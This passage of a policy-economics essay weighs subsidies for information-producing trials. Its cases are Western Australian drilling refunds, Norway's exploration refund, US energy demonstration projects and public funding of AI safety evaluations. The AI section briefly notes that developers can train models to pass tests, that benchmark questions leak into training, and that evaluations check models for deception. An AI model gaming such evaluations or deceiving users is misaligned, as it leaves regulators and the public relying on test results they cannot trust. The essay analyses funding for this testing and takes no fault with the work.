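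The guidelines also require companies to report in the department's standard formats and lodge core in a public library in Perth or Kalgoorlie, where staff check that at least half of it has arrived. A prospector who drills without taking core must supply chemical analyses instead and should spend about a quarter of the drilling cost on them. The department refunds up to A$25,000 for measurements taken down the hole, but only if the company submits the raw data as well as its interpretation.

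By April 2015, the scheme had offered about A$54 million for drilling and paid out about A$21 million to more than 265 projects. The 32nd round awarded A$6.6 million to 39 projects, and in May 2026 the state allocated more than A$7 million to another 46 applicants. Applications for the 34th round closed on 28 August 2026, with an announcement planned for mid to late October. Companies have until 30 November 2027 to drill and report. In 2025, the state government made an election promise to raise the whole scheme's budget to A$18 million a year, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Round 34 of co-funded drilling to drive WA's next resources finds* (2026).

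The successes the government publicises are the grant recipients' own finds. For example, Ora Banda Mining's co-funded gold project led the company to discover a new trend nearby in March 2026. These gains are mostly private. The spillover comes from other companies using the open files, so a better measure would be how often they change their plans after using the released logs and core.

### Four claims about returns

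Three studies have produced four widely quoted figures for the return on each dollar the state spends.

| Return per A$1 | Study | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Economics Consulting Services | Rise in gross state product, 2017 to 2019 |
| 10.3 | ACIL Allen, 2015 | Benefits to the state from more exploration activity |
| 23.7 | ACIL Allen, 2015 | The same, plus predicted new mines |
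| 31 (18.5 to 44) | University of Western Australia, 2020 | Total return to the state, with a 95 per cent confidence interval |

The department that ran the scheme commissioned the ACIL Allen study (Goldsmith 2015). Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, which later took over the scheme, calls all three studies independent but doesn't say who commissioned the other two.

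Two estimates put the benefit of each $1 million that Western Australia spends on its exploration subsidy at $10.3 million and $23.7 million. The lower estimate counts the direct effects of additional exploration and the jobs it creates, according to the state Department of Mines and Petroleum's *EIS study shows multiplier effect of $10.3 million for every $1 million* (2015). A dry hole that nobody learns from employs as many drillers as a useful one, so this estimate has little to do with the reason for the subsidy. The higher estimate adds $13.4 million for mines that a model predicts will follow. Goldsmith lists gains of $6.2 million in taxes and royalties, $3.9 million in construction activity and $3.3 million in new wealth, which appear to make up the $13.4 million. Construction is mostly a cost of a mine, not a gain. The minister at the time warned that the figures reflected high commodity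 prices, according to Mining Weekly's *Study details economic benefits of WA's exploration spend*.

**5.** This figure seems to rest largely on one discovery. The Government of Western Australia's *Report shows significant contribution to WA economy* (2020) puts the value of a gold find at Bellevue at A$122 million, against A$20 million allocated to the scheme over two years. Subtracting the A$20 million leaves A$102 million, about five times the spending. If so, a different two years could have produced a return near zero or a much larger one.

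**31.** This is the only figure with a confidence interval, which excludes both 5 and 10.3. The interval shows how precise the estimate is if the study's method is right, but not whether companies would have made the same discoveries without the scheme.

All four figures cover the whole scheme, including the government's surveys, so none is a return on drilling refunds alone. The 2015 study found that new survey data were the main driver of private exploration. The department's summaries also don't describe a comparison with companies that narrowly missed a grant, which Howell used to test additionality in American energy research. If the figures were net benefits but counted every discovery as additional, the scheme would cover its public cost as long as a fifth of the benefits were additional at a return of 5, or about 3 per cent at a return of 31. But gross state product is not a net benefit,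 because it includes the wages of people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and there are many of them in a mining boom.

Fogarty and Sagerer (2016), in *Exploration externalities and government subsidies*, estimated the return on the state's support for exploration, using a narrow definition of benefits. The expected ratio of benefits to costs is 9.0 at a real discount rate of 5 per cent, 6.7 at 7 per cent and 5.2 at 9 per cent. All three ratios are above the table's lowest figure, 5, and below its other figures. Their estimate seems the best guide of the group, because the narrow definition leaves less room for exaggeration. They found no evidence that drilling refunds are less effective than geological surveys, though this doesn't show that the two are equally effective.

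Fogarty and Sagerer offer another reason why the refunds work. Investors can't easily tell honest exploration companies from dishonest ones, so they hesitate to fund any of them. A grant from an expert panel certifies that a project is sound. If this is the main effect, much of the benefit comes from announcing the winners, and would occur even if the results stayed secret. The state could also get that benefit more cheaply by certifying more projects and paying less to each. But Howell found that American energy grants worked mainly by paying for prototypes, not by certifying firms, so the state would need to test the certification explanation before relying on it.

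### Norway's refund through the tax system

From 2005, an oil company in Norway with no taxable profit could claim a yearly cash refund of 78 per cent of its exploration costs. Companies did not have to compete for the refund or win a panel's approval. The rate matched Norway's combined tax rate on oil profits. Established companies already got the same relief by deducting exploration costs from their profits, and the refund gave it to newcomers without years of waiting.

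A 78 per cent refund looks like a very high matching rate, but the state also took 78 per cent of the profit from a success. The company paid 22 per cent of the cost and kept 22 per cent of the prize, so its abandonment threshold was

(0.22 × c) / (L × 0.22 × P) = c / (LP),

the same as with no tax and no refund. The refund removed a disadvantage for newcomers, but it didn't reward anyone for what others learned from a well.

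This parity was also the economic argument for the scheme when the environmental foundation Bellona complained that it was illegal state aid. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European state-aid rules in Norway, rejected the complaint. In 2022, Norway turned its special tax on oil profits into a cash-flow tax and ended the separate exploration refund. The state now pays companies the special-tax value of their losses each year, whether the losses come from exploration or other spending.

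Norway handled publication separately from its subsidy. Hodgson notes that data from all wells there become public after two years, compared with about five in Britain. A general rule like this covers wells that receive no subsidy, which a disclosure condition on the subsidy can't do.

### Terms a payer can copy

The Western Australian rules adapt easily to other kinds of trial.

| Term | Western Australian version | Version for other trials |
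|---|---|---|
| What to release | Logs, survey data, interpretation and rock core, from dry holes as well as discoveries | The design, the raw data, the analysis and, where possible, samples, whatever the result |
| When | Six months after the first payment | A fixed date, the same for successes and failures |
| Format | Standard reporting formats, with core in a public library | A format that lets users combine results from different firms |
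| Money held back | 20 per cent until the final report and core arrive | At least as much as the firm could gain by not reporting |

Failures and successes are best published after the same delay. If failures were published at once and successes later, rivals would soon learn that an unpublished result meant a success, and the firm would lose part of its head start. A six-month delay still gives a successful explorer some time to seek rights over the surrounding ground before its rivals see the result.

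Western Australia holds back A$36,000 of a maximum ordinary grant. This is probably enough to justify writing a report and delivering core, but a company with a valuable discovery might give it up to keep the details secret. The interim report limits what would be lost, because the department has the logs before it pays anything. Holding back more would strengthen the incentive to report and would cost an honest firm little, since at an interest rate of 10 per cent, waiting three months for A$36,000 costs A$900.

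The harder burden for a small firm is finding the full A$360,000 before the first payment. A payer who wants to reach firms without cash can advance part of the refund and hold back the last part until the results arrive.

When payment comes after the trial, a company can also avoid publishing its results by giving up the money. In Western Australia, a company that misses the deadline for its interim report forfeits the refund, and the funding agreement ends. A company that makes a big enough discovery could miss the deadline on purpose. The public pays nothing in that case, but if successful firms leave more often than unsuccessful ones, the open files will make an area look poorer than it is. A payer can prevent this by making the duty to publish binding from the day the firm signs, whether or not it later claims the money.

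## Deciding when to stop paying: energy demonstration plants

Once trial results are public, the payer can use them to decide whether to pay for another trial. It should stop if the question is settled, if the chance of success has fallen below society's abandonment threshold, or if others would learn too little from one more trial to justify its cost.

An oil explorer can reconsider after every well, but a demonstration plant, meant to show that a technology works at commercial scale, may cost a billion dollars before it produces any result. The firm building the plant also knows more than the funder about rising costs and reluctant lenders.

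### The last cheap moment to stop

Suppose a plant costs 10 to design and 90 to build. If it works, it is worth 80 to the firm and 80 to others, so the payer refunds half of the costs. The design has an even chance of showing that the plant can't work. If the payer and the firm commit to the whole plant at once, society spends 100 for an average benefit of 80 and loses 20 on average. If they build only when the design shows that the plant can work, society gains 0.5 × (160 − 90) − 10 = 25 on average.

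Suppose that even a good design might fail. Starting construction is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 90/160, or 56 per cent. Halfway through, only 45 remains to be spent, so finishing is worthwhile if the chance is at least 28 per cent. A payer can therefore be right to finish a plant that it should not have started. A firm that knows this has a reason to understate its costs until construction is well under way.

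### Eleven carbon capture projects

From 2009, the US Department of Energy selected eleven projects to demonstrate carbon capture and storage, which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and puts it underground. The department spent about $1.1 billion on the projects, and companies finished three of them, according to *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

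Eight of the projects were at coal power plants and received $684 million. Only one of them, Petra Nova in Texas, went into operation, with $195 million of federal money. It started in late 2016, sent its carbon dioxide to an oil field to help extract more oil, and reportedly stopped in May 2020 because oil prices were low. The other three projects were at industrial plants and received $438 million. Two of them, at a hydrogen plant in Texas and an ethanol plant in Illinois, were still running in October 2021. The third ended after receiving $12.8 million, when its owner cancelled the methanol plant it was meant to serve.

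The department paid 13 industrial projects for further design work before picking three for full funding, but it committed to the coal projects at the outset. It negotiated the coal projects' terms in less than three months, a process that can take up to a year. Officials were in a hurry because they had to spend much of the money, which came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, by September 2015.

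Each award still had phases, with milestones and a spending target for each phase. In four coal projects, the department overrode them.

| Project | Planned federal spending up to the phase it reached | Actual federal spending | Firm's share of early costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureGen 2.0 power plant, Illinois | $40 million | $117 million | Cut from 20% to 1% |
| FutureGen 2.0 pipeline and storage, Illinois | $46 million | $84 million | Cut from 17% to 1% |
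| Hydrogen Energy California | $75 million | $153 million | Cut from 50% to 20% |
| Summit Texas Clean Energy | $15 million | $118 million | Cut from 50% to 40%, then 20% |
| Total | $176 million | $472 million | |

None of the four projects reached construction. When they missed milestones, senior officials brought money forward from later phases, 12 times in Summit's case. The department knew by 2012 that Summit was struggling to find private finance. It ended Summit's award in August 2016, four months after its own inspector general had recommended suspending payments. It ended the FutureGen awards in January 2015 because of delays and the approaching deadline. GAO found signs that the department might have gone on funding some of the projects if Congress had extended that deadline.

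Officials and company representatives told GAO that the technical problems were solvable and that the projects failed mainly for economic reasons. Natural gas had become cheap, and Congress had not passed the carbon legislation that companies expected. Others learned from Petra Nova that a company could build capture equipment at this scale and that relying on oil revenue was risky.

Some of the economic lesson was available for much less money. American Electric Power withdrew after its first phase, which cost the department $16.9 million, because it concluded that capture wouldn't pay without carbon legislation. Basin Electric withdrew before receiving any federal money, when better cost estimates showed that even $100 million of aid would not be enough. The four unbuilt projects used different designs, so their engineering studies may have taught others something about costs. But nobody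 needed to design a plant to learn about gas prices or the fate of carbon legislation, which were public.

The industrial projects' better record may not be due to choosing projects in rounds. Their budgets averaged about $360 million, against more than $1.4 billion for the coal projects, and they didn't have to sell electricity in competition with cheap gas. None of the five projects with budgets above $500 million was completed. Petra Nova, a coal project, was completed without a preliminary round.

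### Testing a licence instead of a plant

The ethanol plant in Illinois took six years to get its storage permit, partly because it was one of the first to apply under new rules. Later applicants can learn from its case without another demonstration plant. The department had already paid for this kind of learning through Nuclear Power 2010, a programme it launched in 2002.

US law offered two new kinds of reactor licence. An early site permit approved a site before a company committed to building there, and a combined licence allowed a company to build and operate a reactor with a single approval. No company had used either, and the first to apply would otherwise have had to pay to find out how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission interpreted the rules. The government split this cost equally with industry, according to the National Academies. It also helped to pay for guidance on applications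 and for work on regulatory questions common to all applicants, the Department of Energy said at the time. In 2005 it spent about $10 million on testing the new licensing processes, according to the White House.

By September 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued site permits for Clinton in Illinois, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and North Anna in Virginia, and had accepted nine applications for combined licences, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Power Deployment Scorecard*. The department had agreed to share the cost of only two demonstrations of the combined licence. It also published what the three site-permit applicants had learned. The Vogtle plant in Georgia later became the reference case for licensing the AP1000, one of the new reactor designs (Taxpayers for Common Sense 2010).

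The nine applications aren't a reliable measure of the programme's effect, because a 2005 law also offered tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays. The insurance was arguably a cheaper way to persuade a company to go first, since it would cost the government little if the new process worked. The department could also have learned at lower cost by paying for one site permit before the others. Instead it ran the three projects side by side, so none could make full use of the others' experience. But waiting would have delayed the later applications, and some questions were specific to each site.

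A licensing test has a natural end because the regulator, not the applicant or the payer, makes a public decision. Even so, the department used a date to decide when to stop paying. Federal support was due to end with the 2010 fiscal year, according to what appears to be a department text reposted on the forum NukeWorker. In June 2010, Vogtle's licence still had no approval date, and the commission didn't grant it until 2012. A licence also couldn't show what a reactor would cost to build. Vogtle's two new reactors started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

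### The awards cancelled since 2025

The department set up an Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in December 2021, partly to manage large projects better. The office made a "go/no-go" decision between project phases, generally asked firms to pay at least half of the cost, and required an independent assessment of any project that received more than $100 million. By November 2025 it had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026).

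By then the department was cancelling awards on a large scale. In May 2025 it ended 24, mostly for carbon capture and other ways to reduce emissions, and put the saving at $3.6 billion (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Announces Termination of 24 Projects*). In October it announced the end of 321 awards for 223 projects, worth $7.56 billion, saying that the projects did too little for the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not repay taxpayers (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, 2025). The two rounds included 35 of the demonstration office's projects, worth up to $6.4 billion.

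Poor economic prospects are a good reason to stop paying, and after the coal projects it would be wrong to assume that every award deserved to continue. But the department gave GAO no analysis of how the demonstration awards had failed its standards. In January 2026, a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in favour of the city of St Paul and several non-profit groups, which had argued that the October cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In July, the government acknowledged in court documents that it had ended the grants, worth $7.6 billion, "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026).

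The department did not choose which hydrogen hubs to cancel based on how much others would learn from each one. It cancelled up to $1.2 billion for a hub in California and up to $1 billion for one in the Pacific Northwest. It spared one in Texas and another shared by West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to clean-energy supporters quoted in Newsmax's *Court Says WH Illegally Blocked Billions in Clean Energy Grants* (2026).

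Courts have since reversed some decisions. In June 2026, a judge overturned the cancellation of 11 more awards, worth $82.1 million (DiGangi 2026, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*). In August, a divided appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to reclaim climate grants over a policy disagreement alone (Lawrence 2026, *$20B in federal climate grants unblocked by appeals court*).

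In September 2026, GAO's *Funding Status* reported that 155 projects worth $9.1 billion had been canceled and that projects worth $19.6 billion had been allowed to continue. These figures cover awards under two laws, which may be one reason they differ from the department's. Briseño's *GAO Says Energy Dept. Cut $9.1B In Projects Under Trump* (2026) reports that the demonstration office took the deepest cut.

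The department's April 2026 list of awards to keep or modify left many firms without a clear answer. It omitted 364 of the 648 awards on two lists from October 2025, according to *Continued uncertainty* (2026) by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an environmental group.

### What the power to withdraw does to a firm

A payer needs the power to withdraw, but a firm deciding whether to start a project will consider how the payer might use that power. The department's standard terms let it refuse to fund the next phase "in its sole discretion". One of the listed considerations is whether the project still supports the department's goals, so a change of goals can end a project that has met every milestone.

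In the example, the firm pays 5 for the design and 45 for construction, and gains 80 if the plant works. If the payer withdraws before construction even though the design is good, the firm would have to pay the full 90 to build. That is more than the 80 it could gain, so it would give up and lose its 5. If the payer withdraws halfway through construction and the firm can't raise the money to finish, it loses 27.5. The table gives the highest chance of withdrawal at which the firm would still start.

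| Firm's gain if the plant works | Payer may withdraw after the design | Payer may withdraw halfway through construction |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71% | 43% |
| 60 | 33% | 13% |

Withdrawing support between phases does less damage than withdrawing it in the middle of construction. The risk of withdrawal most easily deters the firms with the least to gain. A firm that would gain 120 would build the plant without help, so the risk would not deter it. An unreliable payer therefore supports mostly inframarginal trials, which would have run anyway.

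There is little evidence of this effect so far. GAO warned that companies might reconsider future partnerships with the government, but it didn't measure whether they had. Its survey does show that slow decisions also cause problems. Of 36 recipients that had sent invoices, 15 reported late payment. Some firms waiting for a go/no-go decision expected the delay to harm their schedules and budgets, because they couldn't start the next phase or use its funds.

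### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by stage, with published criteria | The payer keeps funding a failing project, or stops a good one for unrelated reasons | Senior officials can waive the criteria |
| Cap on the number of plants | Later plants teach little | The cap may shut out a better design that arrives late |
| Rising private share | The firm hides bad news | Firms without cash drop out |
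| Independent decision to continue | Officials don't want to admit failure | The department can dismiss or ignore the decision-makers |
| Termination payment | Firms fear a change of policy | Justified changes of policy also cost more |

Paying in stages limits losses only if the payer enforces the limits. If the department had kept to its planned spending on the four unbuilt coal projects, it would have saved $296 million. The best criteria for continuing to pay are events that neither side can easily fake, such as a regulator's decision, a signed contract to sell power or a lender's commitment. Lenders study a project closely and lose money if they are wrong, so their refusal should lower the payer's estimate of the project's chances. If the department had required Summit to find lenders before giving it more than the planned $15 million, the department could have avoided spending $103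 million.

A payer can cap the number of plants for each question it wants answered. A cap for a whole industry would be too crude, because two plants with different designs may provide more information than two with the same design. The payer should also be ready to raise the cap if the first results conflict, since a third trial can then add more information than the second did. Choosing three projects from 13 was a cap of this kind.

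Cost sharing helps most when the firm knows more than the government. In the example, a firm that pays half of the construction cost will go ahead only if the chance of success is above 56 per cent, which is also the threshold for society. If the firm paid only 1 per cent, it would go ahead at any chance above about 1 per cent, so its decision would reveal little about the plant's prospects. By cutting the coal firms' shares, the department therefore lost a useful signal when it most needed one. If a firm's share rises from phase to phase, the firm will stop too soon unless the later work teaches others less.

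Paying in advance is also a better test than promising to pay later. The department says that two companies persuaded it to keep supporting Summit by promising to pay it $13.8 million if the project didn't complete its first phase. In 2021 the department sued them for the money.

Having an independent body decide whether to continue would have helped with the coal projects, because the energy secretary personally ordered the cuts in the FutureGen firms' cost shares after officials had warned of serious risks. GAO doubted that better procedures alone would restrain senior officials and suggested regular reports to Congress. The demonstration office lost 85 per cent of its staff between January and June 2025, including everyone who did its independent assessments, and an outside advisory board last met in October 2024. An independent body would need legal protection and its own budget, and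 it might still stop too many projects to avoid blame for failures.

The same weakness affects nuclear projects. The department supported NuScale Power's first small modular reactor plant, which the partners abandoned in November 2023. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) audited the award and found that the department had not adequately evaluated risks beforehand or structured the award to monitor performance.

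A termination payment compensates a firm that has met the criteria if the payer still withdraws. In the example, refunding the firm's 5 when the payer withdraws after a good design would raise the highest risk of withdrawal the firm would accept from 71 to 83 per cent. A payment of 10 would persuade the firm to start whatever the risk, because it would also make up for the even chance of a bad design. A payment of 35 would equal the firm's whole loss, so the payer would have to take that loss into account before withdrawing. But if the payer also paid 10 after a bad design, a firm with a hopeless project would make a profit of 5 just by applying.

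Congress can also restrict agencies' power to withdraw. A bill that both chambers passed in late 2026 would generally stop agencies from revoking permits for fully permitted projects, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). The bill protects permits but not awards, so a firm could keep its permission to build and still lose its funding.

### Local jobs

A sceptic could object that politicians will follow none of these rules, because they fund plants to bring jobs to particular places. There is evidence for this. Officials justified paying the coal projects faster partly by the need to maintain employment, and they chose the FutureGen projects without competition, on the energy secretary's instructions. The 2025 cancellations suggest that politicians can also end a project for reasons unrelated to what could be learned from it.

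Defenders of staged programmes usually reply that these programmes have stopped failing projects. The industrial carbon capture programme lost only $12.8 million on the project that didn't go ahead. Even the four badly managed coal projects stopped before construction, after an average of $118 million in federal spending. Budgets for the coal projects averaged more than $1.4 billion in public and private money, so the government could have lost far more if it had committed all its funding at the start.

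This reply is persuasive about the size of the losses but less so about the politics. In three of the four cases, a legal deadline or an inspector general's report seems to have done more to end the funding than the department's own milestones. Political pressure to continue is also likely to grow during construction, when a plant employs the most people and the economic case for finishing it is strongest. A payer can reduce that pressure by publishing its stopping criteria before it chooses the sites, when nobody knows whose jobs are at stake.

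## Public money for AI safety evaluations

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving users. These tests, usually called evaluations, are trials with informational spillovers. But unlike an oil company, which can't change the rock under its lease, an AI developer can alter a model the day after a test, train it to pass the test, and decide which outsiders may examine it.

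### Who learns from a test

The developer gains a good deal from testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a rigorous outside audit can help it find faults before they cause an expensive incident, win the trust of business and government customers, stand out in competitive tenders and have evidence to use in court. A payer doesn't need to reward these private gains, because the developer already takes them into account.

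Rivals learn from a developer's tests which failures to look for and how. These lessons are especially useful to developers of less capable models, who may face the same risks later. Rivals also gain when a test prevents an accident, because one accident can damage a whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. The developer that runs the test gets none of these gains and may prefer its rivals not to have them.

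Firms that build products on a model can rely on one thorough test instead of each running their own. The developer captures part of their gain, since a well-tested model is easier to sell. Regulators can't see a model's capabilities directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as acting on public scores, incident reports and news coverage, so a reliable test improves their decisions. The public gains when a test prevents harm, but the developer captures that gain only if it would have had to compensate the victims.

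All these gains depend on someone acting differently because of the result. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models. Brundage and colleagues report that both have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the Trump administration's 2026 decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June 2026 the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

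### Whether there are too few tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat testing as a public good. They study benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In their model, a score is

s = q + x + e/B,

where q is the quality that people want to know about, x is a systematic bias, e is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. The bias might arise because a model saw the questions during training. If validity falls by half, the variance of the noise quadruples, so a small difference between two models' scores may mean nothing.

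Keeping a benchmark valid costs money, and its producer captures only a share of the value. Suppose, as an invented example, that spending I million on a benchmark creates value of 8√I million. Society gains most when the producer spends 16 million, but a producer that captures half of the value spends only 4 million. This reduces the net gain to society from 16 million to 12 million. If public money covered 50 per cent of the spending, equal to other people's share of the value, total spending would rise to 16 million.

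This result follows from the assumption that producers capture only part of the value, so a payer would have to estimate their share to work out the size of the shortfall. Other evidence suggests that what is missing is mainly independent testing. Developers test their own models, and academics and customers test the public versions, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently.

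Some reasons for weak testing have nothing to do with spillovers. Safety teams can face pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a release date. Customers also struggle to tell how careful a developer is, so a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. A subsidy based on what others learn from a test wouldn't fix either problem, but a rule that applied to every developer might.

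### Who pays now

Britain is the largest known public funder of AI safety evaluations. AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing and research (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for the money, but if spread over three years it would add £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent of the current annual budget.

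The Budget confirmed that sum and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The technology trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget and called the increase "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies have good reason to support public testing that benefits them and that they don't pay for.

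The United States spends much less. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need nearly $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed. The bill to fund CAISI's parent department for fiscal 2027 was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into that fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

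Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. At $1.30 to the pound, their annual figures of £66 million and $10 million give a ratio of more than eight, so the two comparisons probably count different things.

The European Union relies more on legal duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and the EU's AI Office supervises the developers. Most of the cost therefore falls on the companies rather than the EU budget.

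Philanthropy and payments from developers fund private testing organisations. Their contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't work out the total. The organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, at between 21 and 50, and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20.

Developers can also pay in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats. If a testing body accepted credits on that scale, it would depend financially on the companies whose models it tested.

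### An invented example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a test of a new model costs 2 million. The test is worth 1.2 million to the developer, 0.5 million to each of four rivals and 3 million to the public, including the firms that use the model. Its total value is 6.2 million, so running it would bring society a net gain of 4.2 million. But the developer would lose 0.8 million by running the test, so it doesn't.

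A payment of 0.8 million is just enough to persuade the developer to run the test. The most to pay is the external value of 5 million, because a larger payment could persuade the developer to run a test that costs more than it is worth. A matching rate based on the others' share of the value would be 5/6.2, or 81 per cent. The next table compares these payments, with amounts in millions and a shadow cost of public funds of 0.3.

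| Payment | Cost to the payer | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain | Highest test cost at which the developer would go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Flat payment of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.96 | 2 |
| Refund of 81 per cent | 1.61 | 0.81 | 3.72 | 6.2 |
| Flat payment of 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

The payment of 0.8 million is best if the payer knows the test costs 2 million, but only the larger payments still work if the test turns out to cost 3 million. Once the shadow cost is included, the refund should be slightly lower, at 76 per cent.

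The payer doesn't need a precise estimate of the external value to justify the smallest payment. Counting the loss from raising the money, a payment of 0.8 million is worthwhile if the test is worth at least 1.04 million to others. The payment would still be worthwhile if the estimate of 5 million were almost five times too high.

The five developers together gain 3.2 million from the test, which is more than it costs. They could fund it themselves in proportion to their gains, with 0.75 million from the developer and about 0.31 million from each rival. Each rival would rather let the others pay, but a compulsory levy on the industry would solve that problem without taxpayers' money. Even acting together, though, the developers would reject a test that cost 4 million, because they would ignore the 3 million it is worth to the public. Public money is therefore most useful for tests that mainly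 protect people outside the industry.

### When the developer already has to test

If the developer has to run the test anyway, the 0.8 million payment adds nothing. A payer should therefore find out which tests the law or a promise already requires, and how binding those requirements are.

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring outside tests. Companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluations, and in return are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. The requirement also applies only as far as a signatory can find qualified testers. Paying a signatory for such an evaluation would mostly fund something it already had to do, but paying to train more testers could increase the number of evaluations, because fewer companies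 could claim they had found no one qualified.

California's main law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any. A subsidy in California can therefore still fund independent tests that would not otherwise happen. A few months before the Act was signed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called third-party evaluation a key way to make the industry more transparent. They also noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits. Once such a bill becomes law, a subsidy for the required audit pays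 for something the developer has to buy anyway.

Developers' promises are harder to judge. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Many developers have also tied their release decisions to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as Dave and colleagues note, and they can't apply those thresholds without testing for the capabilities.

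Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer in the example would keep a promise to run the test even without the payment. Each extra test would then cost the treasury 2.7 million and society 2.8 million, far less than its value of 6.2 million. With these numbers, the payment is worthwhile if more than about 6 per cent of the funded tests would not otherwise happen, though a payer with a fixed budget should require a much higher share.

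Even when a test is certain to happen, a subsidy can pay for a deeper or more independent test, or for the release of its results. Suppose the law requires a basic test that costs 1 million and is worth 0.9 million to the developer and 2.5 million to others. Extending it to a full test costs another 1 million and adds 0.3 million in value to the developer and 2.5 million to others. A subsidy of 0.7 million is enough for the developer to run the full test. If the public funder instead refunded about 81 per cent of the whole cost, half of the 1.61 million would go to the basic test, which the law already requires.

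A payer could use Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels to define the extra depth. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company as well as its models. If a law required the first level, the payer could refund part of the added cost of the second. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and research grants should fund the work to make them so.

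The payer can make an evaluation more independent by covering the extra cost of hiring outsiders instead of using the developer's own staff. Paying for the results to be published can be cheap, since the test has already been done. If publication would cost the developer 0.4 million in lost sales, paying that amount on condition of disclosure would be enough to make the results public.

### Who should receive the money

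A payer can refund the developer's costs, pay an independent tester, or spend nothing and require the test at the developer's expense.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refund part of the developer's costs | The developer knows the model best and has full access to it | The payer funds tests that the developer would have run anyway, and the developer controls the results |
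| Pay an independent tester | The tester can look for problems that the developer would rather not find | The tester still needs the developer's cooperation |
| Require the test at the developer's expense | It costs taxpayers little and covers careless developers too | The developer has a reason to choose a lenient tester and do the minimum |

Giving developers a refund also encourages them to relabel the quality testing they already do, much of which they could describe as safety evaluation.

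Paying an independent tester with public money avoids that problem, but the tester still depends on developers for access. Testers take part by invitation and need good relations with a developer to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them this access. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities AISI found in their models. A legal right of access would protect testers from pressure by developers better than a larger grant would.

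A public tester can also displace private testing. If AISI tests a model for free, the developer may cancel its own similar test, just as rivals in the slot-machine model cut back when a payer hires one firm to run trials. The public tester can limit this by choosing tests that the developer would run badly because of its own interests.

The supply of testers limits how much testing any funder can buy quickly. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector. If there are only a few hundred specialists, part of a large increase in funding will go to raising salaries or moving people between testing bodies. A government can also pay for better tools. Under the British scheme described in *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the state will be an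 early customer for technology that tests the security and resilience of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

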